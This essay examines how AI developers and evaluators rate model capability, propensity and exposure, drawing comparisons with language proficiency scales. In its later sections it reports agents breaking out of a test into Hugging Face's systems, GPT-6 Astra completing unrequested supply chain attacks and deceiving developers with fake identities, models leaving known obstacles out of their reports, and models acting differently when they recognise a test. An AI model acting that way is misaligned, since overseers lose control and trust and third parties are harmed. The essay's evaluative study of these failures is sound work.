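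The new wording is probably the better descriptor by the CEFR's standards, because "significantly help" is vague, whereas evaluators can at least try to compare a model's advice with a specialist's. But the new threshold is also harder to meet, and thezvi argues that it wrongly treats missing expertise as the only obstacle that counts. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Rewording a descriptor on a language scale might move a few learners by a level, but rewording CB-2 can decide whether a developer owes the public stronger safeguards, so a change that makes the threshold harder to reach should be called a revision.

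### Assigning a level when the evidence is incomplete

In August 2026, while GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

An examiner who can't tell whether a candidate is at B2 normally withholds the certificate. "Cannot rule out" reverses the burden of proof, so that a model counts as dangerous until someone shows otherwise. This makes sense because missing safeguards could let an attacker into a hospital's computers, which is much worse than delaying a product and annoying its users with unneeded ones.

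The reversal also makes sense because attackers can try repeatedly. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing a certain attack, that success rate would be too low for a helpline, but an attacker who can try 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, provided the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. It is also hard to show that a success rate is low, since even 20 failures in 20 attempts are compatible with a rate of nearly 14 per cent.

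A level assigned in this way may reflect how much testing was done more than what the model can do. Two models could both count as Critical, one because it has broken into hardened systems and the other because nobody has finished testing it. A developer should therefore publish the reason along with the level.

OpenAI's reasons for the September rating were fairly strong. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, during which it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Generalising from these examples to "many" critical systems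 still takes some judgement, although a great many systems depend on browsers and operating systems.

Anthropic sometimes compares a new model with an earlier one instead. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new worrying tendencies. This resembles using an anchor item to link two questionnaires. The comparison saves a lot of testing, but any mistake in the earlier model's rating carries over to the new model's.

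Both companies write their own descriptors, assign the levels and bear the resulting costs. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold, and that its new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. There may be good reasons to revise a scale after its first hard case. Still, a company that rates its own models and pays more when the rating is higher would have trouble convincing others that its ratings are impartial.

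### A scale for automated research

Developers also worry about AI that speeds up the development of more capable AI, which might leave people less time to understand and control each new model. In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how far this has gone in its own laboratories. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the most important intermediate levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

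Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL5. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, puts "leads" in quotation marks. This is sensible because the person who leads a project usually decides its purpose, and AL4 doesn't require that.

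The levels describe how people and a machine divide the work, not how able the machine is. The share at AL4 could rise because Claude got better, because staff came to trust it more, or because the work changed. Suppose a laboratory has 100 equally weighted tasks and Claude leads one. If the staff then give Claude 34 small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, it leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26 per cent, although nothing has changed in the original 100.

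Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal messages and documents. These models may share blind spots with the system they rate, and written records may not show accurately who had the ideas. Anthropic could check a few hundred of the ratings by asking the people who did the work. Until it does, the rise since February is better evidence than the exact figure, provided that the same judge rated both months. Even if the August figure alone were six times too high, there would still be an increase.

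OpenAI has a capability threshold for the same concern. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. thezvi, who quotes the card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that Astra is the first model rated High for AI self-improvement that OpenAI has released to the public. A company could have such a model and delegate very little to it, or delegate a great deal to a weaker one. OpenAI's threshold therefore does not show how much work a company delegates to its models, and Anthropic's index is weak evidence of how capable those models are.

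### From ability to harm

The older wording of CB-2 was about helping people, so testing a model alone can't show whether it meets the description. An evaluator has to observe what people achieve with and without the model. The same problem came up with machine translation, where the ILR level applied to a reader and a machine together.

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a trial of this kind with 153 novices and mid-2025 language models. Of the 77 people who had help from a model, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the core laboratory sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6 per cent) who had no such help.

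About 19 out of 20 novices failed even with a chatbot's help, which is evidence that having one in 2025 was not enough for just any novice to succeed at such work. A model that answers written questions about laboratory work may therefore be of limited use to someone who has never done any, perhaps because much of the difficulty is in handling materials, noticing mistakes and knowing what to ask.

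The trial had too few successes to rule out an effect from the models. The difference between the groups could plausibly lie anywhere from about 9 percentage points in favour of working without a model to 6 points in favour of working with one. A model that nearly doubled the success rate would be compatible with these results. Reliably detecting a true doubling would take around 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part. The trial also didn't measure the effect on experts, who may gain more from a model because they can tell good advice from bad.

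The trial can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help novices, and no comparable laboratory trial of them has appeared. A study with human participants takes months to plan and run, while developers release new models every few weeks. A failure to find much help in 2025 is therefore a weak reason to lower a safeguard now. Higher benchmark scores since then don't prove that novices would do better today either, because the trial gives reason to doubt that inference.

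In cybersecurity, a model can carry out the whole task on a computer, so less separates success in a test from real harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong protections and no planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

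The models received a goal and had to invent their own methods, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's Critical level, but the conditions were easier than that wording suggests. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No human defenders were watching, some of the usual protections were off, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' networks, did not use cloud services.

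The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which shows that it is reliable on this network. But the attempts amount to only one test item, and the model might fail every time on another network. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or get past a capable security team. Both judgements seem right, and a descriptor that mentioned active defenders would make it easier to express both.

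Some of the limits could also have made the models look less capable than they are. AISI points out that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might improve their performance. It didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is the basis of the CB thresholds for weapons.

### Propensity and the suitable range

A billing chatbot that refunds everyone who complains is expensive, and one that refuses valid claims will drive customers away, so its owner wants a level of generosity somewhere in between. Greater ability doesn't involve this tradeoff, because being better at reading invoices never makes a chatbot worse at settling disputes.

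*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale for tendencies of this kind. It extends the ADeLe method, in which a model judge rates how much of an ability each question demands. For a tendency, the judge instead gives each question two numbers, the lowest and highest levels of the tendency at which a system is likely to answer correctly.

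Each rubric defines a propensity and describes seven levels from −3 to +3, with examples. The team wrote rubrics for four propensities:

- a preference for red over blue
- risk aversion, from reckless to overcautious
- extraversion, from preferring to be alone to seeking company
- ultracrepidarianism, or readiness to pronounce on things one doesn't know

One example offers a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50 per cent chance of 30 dollars, and a 1 per cent chance of 500 dollars. These are worth 10, 15 and 5 dollars on average, so the correct choice is the 50 per cent chance of 30 dollars. A very reckless system would choose the 1 per cent chance of 500 dollars, and a slightly overcautious one would take the certain 10 dollars. The suitable range for risk aversion in this example is −3 to 1.

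The team's formula for the chance of success is

P = A × σ(s(θ − l)) × σ(s(u − θ))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Here θ is the system's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits, and s is the steepness. The first σ term is small for a system far below the lower limit, and the second is small for one far above the upper limit. The factor A scales the result so that P is exactly 1 in the middle of the range. The team also makes the curve steeper for narrow ranges, which keeps P close to 50 per cent at the limits.

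With the team's basic steepness of 1, the adjusted steepness for this question is 1.65 and A is 1.08. The table compares the resulting chances with those from an ordinary capability curve for a task of difficulty 1.

| Level of the system | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion, suitable range −3 to 1 | 54% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% | 4% |
| An ability, task difficulty 1 | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

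If too much of something is never harmful, the upper limit is infinite, the second term becomes 1, and the formula reduces to the ordinary capability curve. The same model therefore covers both kinds of scale. Removing the lower limit instead allows it to describe a tendency where less is always better.

The range of propensity levels at which a system can still succeed depends on the situation. Suppose a system prefers red to blue and must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue one 101, even a slight preference for red could lead it to the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds 200, only a strong preference would. A task that requires a propensity close to zero, such as making a hiring decision without bias, also differs from one that the propensity doesn't affect, such as adding numbers.

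A cut-off for a propensity therefore makes little sense unless it is set for a specific job. A system with a risk aversion of 2 would do badly on the question about the three prizes but might be the right choice for checking drug doses.

### What the propensity experiments found

The team wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each propensity and kept them easy, so that wrong answers would mostly reflect tendencies rather than lack of ability. They tested 12 language models, each without a system prompt and with seven different system prompts to lean towards one extreme or the other or stay neutral. They then used the right and wrong answers to estimate the propensity that best fitted the formula.

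Without a system prompt, most models scored fairly close to zero, but some did not, such as Llama 3.2, which scored −2.79 on risk aversion, near the reckless end of the scale. System prompts usually moved the measured propensity in the requested direction. The correlation between requested and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Introversion was the exception, as only 4 of the 12 models reached 0.9 and Nemotron's correlation was 0.12.

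Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest using the method to test how well a model resists such pressure. The high correlations show how much a propensity depends on instructions. A developer's measurement with a neutral prompt may therefore be of little use in predicting how the model will behave once a customer has added two pages of instructions. The estimates can also fail at the extremes. For OpenAI's o1, one prompt gave a value of −13.68 with a margin of error of 393, on a scale meant to run from −3 to +3. This is probably the same problem the Swiss team had with learners who got the top rating on everything.

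The team then checked whether propensities help predict success on other questions. They used 360 questions with accompanying texts. Half of the questions could not be answered from the text, so a model that always gave an answer would do badly. A statistical program predicted each model's right and wrong answers, first from the 18 ADeLe demands alone and then with the demand for ultracrepidarianism added. On the measure that Zhou and colleagues used for ADeLe, the average score rose from 0.686 to 0.703 for models prompted to be timid, from 0.673 to 0.689 for neutral ones, and from 0.670 to 0.689 for overconfident ones.

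They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks, such as law school entrance exams, with three of the propensities added. When the program had already seen questions from the same benchmark, the gain was 0.0015, no more than chance could explain. When it had to predict results on an unseen benchmark, the gain was 0.019, and predictions improved for 10 of 12 models.

These gains are small, and they don't show that propensities matter as much as abilities. They are most convincing on unfamiliar benchmarks, where a buyer would most need the help. Exam questions are a poor test of propensities, since question writers try to make tendencies such as extraversion irrelevant. The team expects larger effects in long tasks, social situations and work in which a system takes actions, but hasn't tested this yet. The paper gives some evidence that propensities can be put on a scale, but none of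 the four it covers is a tendency to deceive or to exceed one's authority, which developers worry about most.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. Both complaints concern the model's behavior rather than how capable it is. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale at the Critical level, so the level alone could not have distinguished the two models.

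OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and presented it as its most capable model for complex professional work. The card describes it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model's conduct matches what its developers intend), but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds close to one of the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been much better than GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI has not published a minimum standard of honesty in reporting that a model must meet before release.

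OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers conduct in a long chapter on alignment, with tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving users. A separate chapter covers dangerous capabilities, and only these have named levels with consequences attached. The decision about GPT-6.1 shows that OpenAI will act on conduct without such a level. This is to its credit, but without a level the standard is left entirely to the company's discretion.

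### Two tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI used the incident to design a test that gave models extremely hard tasks and recorded whether they tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI reported that Sol did so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none, and called Astra its most aligned model to date.

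Four weeks later, AISI published results from a different simulation, which recorded how often models completed a supply chain attack against targets outside their assigned task. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. The figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In both tests, the developers' usual cyber safeguards were not blocking anything.

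| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attempted to attack surrounding systems | – | 56% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an unrequested supply chain attack | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Sol looks much worse in one row and Astra in the other. Part of the explanation may be that AISI counted completed attacks, which require ability as well as inclination. Suppose both attempted an attack in 30 per cent of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 97 per cent. They would then complete attacks in 6.3 and 29.1 per cent of runs, very close to AISI's figures, with no difference in inclination. AISI did find that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activities more often in general, including deceiving software developers with fake identities, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference. An evaluator could separate ability from inclination by reporting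 attempts and successes in different columns.

The tests also created different opportunities for misbehavior. OpenAI based its test on a known failure and had strengthened its training after the incident, so Astra may have learned to avoid that particular failure. In its own work, AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable for designing tests, but warned that a full assessment must also find failures that no earlier model has shown.

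Astra's conduct was mixed even within AISI's simulation. It often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack elsewhere. A single level for "staying within scope" would hide the difference between asking, misreading the answer and ignoring a clear limit, although a developer would have to fix each differently.

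### When a system recognises a test

AISI considers the main limitation of its results to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. A model might behave better when it detects a test, or worse if it treats the targets as unreal, so the figure of 29.2 per cent could be too high or too low for real use. AISI concludes only that such behaviour is possible outside a simulation.

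A low rate of bad conduct in a test is especially hard to interpret. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but exceeds its authority in 10 per cent of the others. The evaluator will record a rate of 2 per cent, while a company using the model will experience a rate of 10 per cent. More tests of the same kind won't reduce this error.

The problem seems to be growing. The GPT-6.2 card reports more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi concludes that similar alignment scores for the two models should count as a decline, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. That may be too harsh, since a model can recognise a test without behaving differently. But the evaluator has to show that the model's behaviour didn't change, which takes more evidence than a high score.

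This affects capability tests less, at least when the model succeeds. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has shown that it can, regardless of what it noticed about the test. A failure is less conclusive, because the model might have done better if it had tried harder. In tests of conduct, a good result proves little, because a system can behave well for an hour and still behave badly later.

### Thresholds on capability alone, or three scales

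Risk depends on at least capability, propensity and exposure. Exposure means what the system can access, who can use it, and how closely people supervise it. An evaluator could rate capability, propensity and exposure on separate scales.

The strongest argument for setting thresholds by capability alone is that someone other than the developer may control what the other two scales measure. The models that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested mostly adopted the tendencies they were prompted to have. If a criminal can persuade a model to help with an attack, or steals a copy and retrains it, its good conduct in the developer's tests won't prevent harm. A capability threshold is also hard to dismiss. With three scales, a developer eager to release a dangerous model could use an overly favorable conduct score to offset its capability score.

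But capability alone is not enough to rate risk. It could not distinguish GPT-6.1 Astra from GPT-6 Astra, and it can't distinguish two configurations of the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, which is for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The two have the same underlying ability, but it would be a mistake to treat them as equally risky to release to the public.

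OpenAI's account of Critical models also goes beyond capability. It lists two ways Astra could cause severe harm, through use by malicious people or through unauthorised actions the model takes with no malicious user involved. The model's propensity to cause harm matters little when a determined attacker can get round it, but without an attacker it may determine whether any harm occurs.

Exposure is easier to verify than propensity, because people can often check it without relying on the model's behaviour. For example, a company can verify that a billing chatbot has no permission to issue refunds above 50 dollars. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and that it relies more heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave. At each stage, the company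 judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Anthropic has published some figures that an exposure scale could use. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its busiest internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions made that month.

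The three scales are not independent, though. A more capable model may be better at escaping isolation, so the same restrictions give less protection as capability rises. OpenAI drew this lesson from the Hugging Face incident and no longer relies on isolation alone. A rating such as "no internet access" should therefore list the models the restriction has been tested against.

Evaluators should not average the three, because a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another, just as a perfect explanation of the refund policy can't make up for refunding the wrong invoice. A better rule is to set minimum safeguards by capability, then add more or stop the release if there is evidence of bad conduct. Good conduct in tests should not reduce the minimum until evaluators can show that it continues when a model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Evaluators can give some credit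 for access restrictions sooner, if outsiders have checked them against a model at least as capable.

This rule would be too strict for most chatbots. A billing assistant far below every dangerous threshold has no minimum to set, and nearly all its risk comes from its conduct and permissions. Its owner can measure how often it grants refunds the policy doesn't allow and how often it refuses refunds the policy does allow, then set the refund limit according to the losses she can bear.
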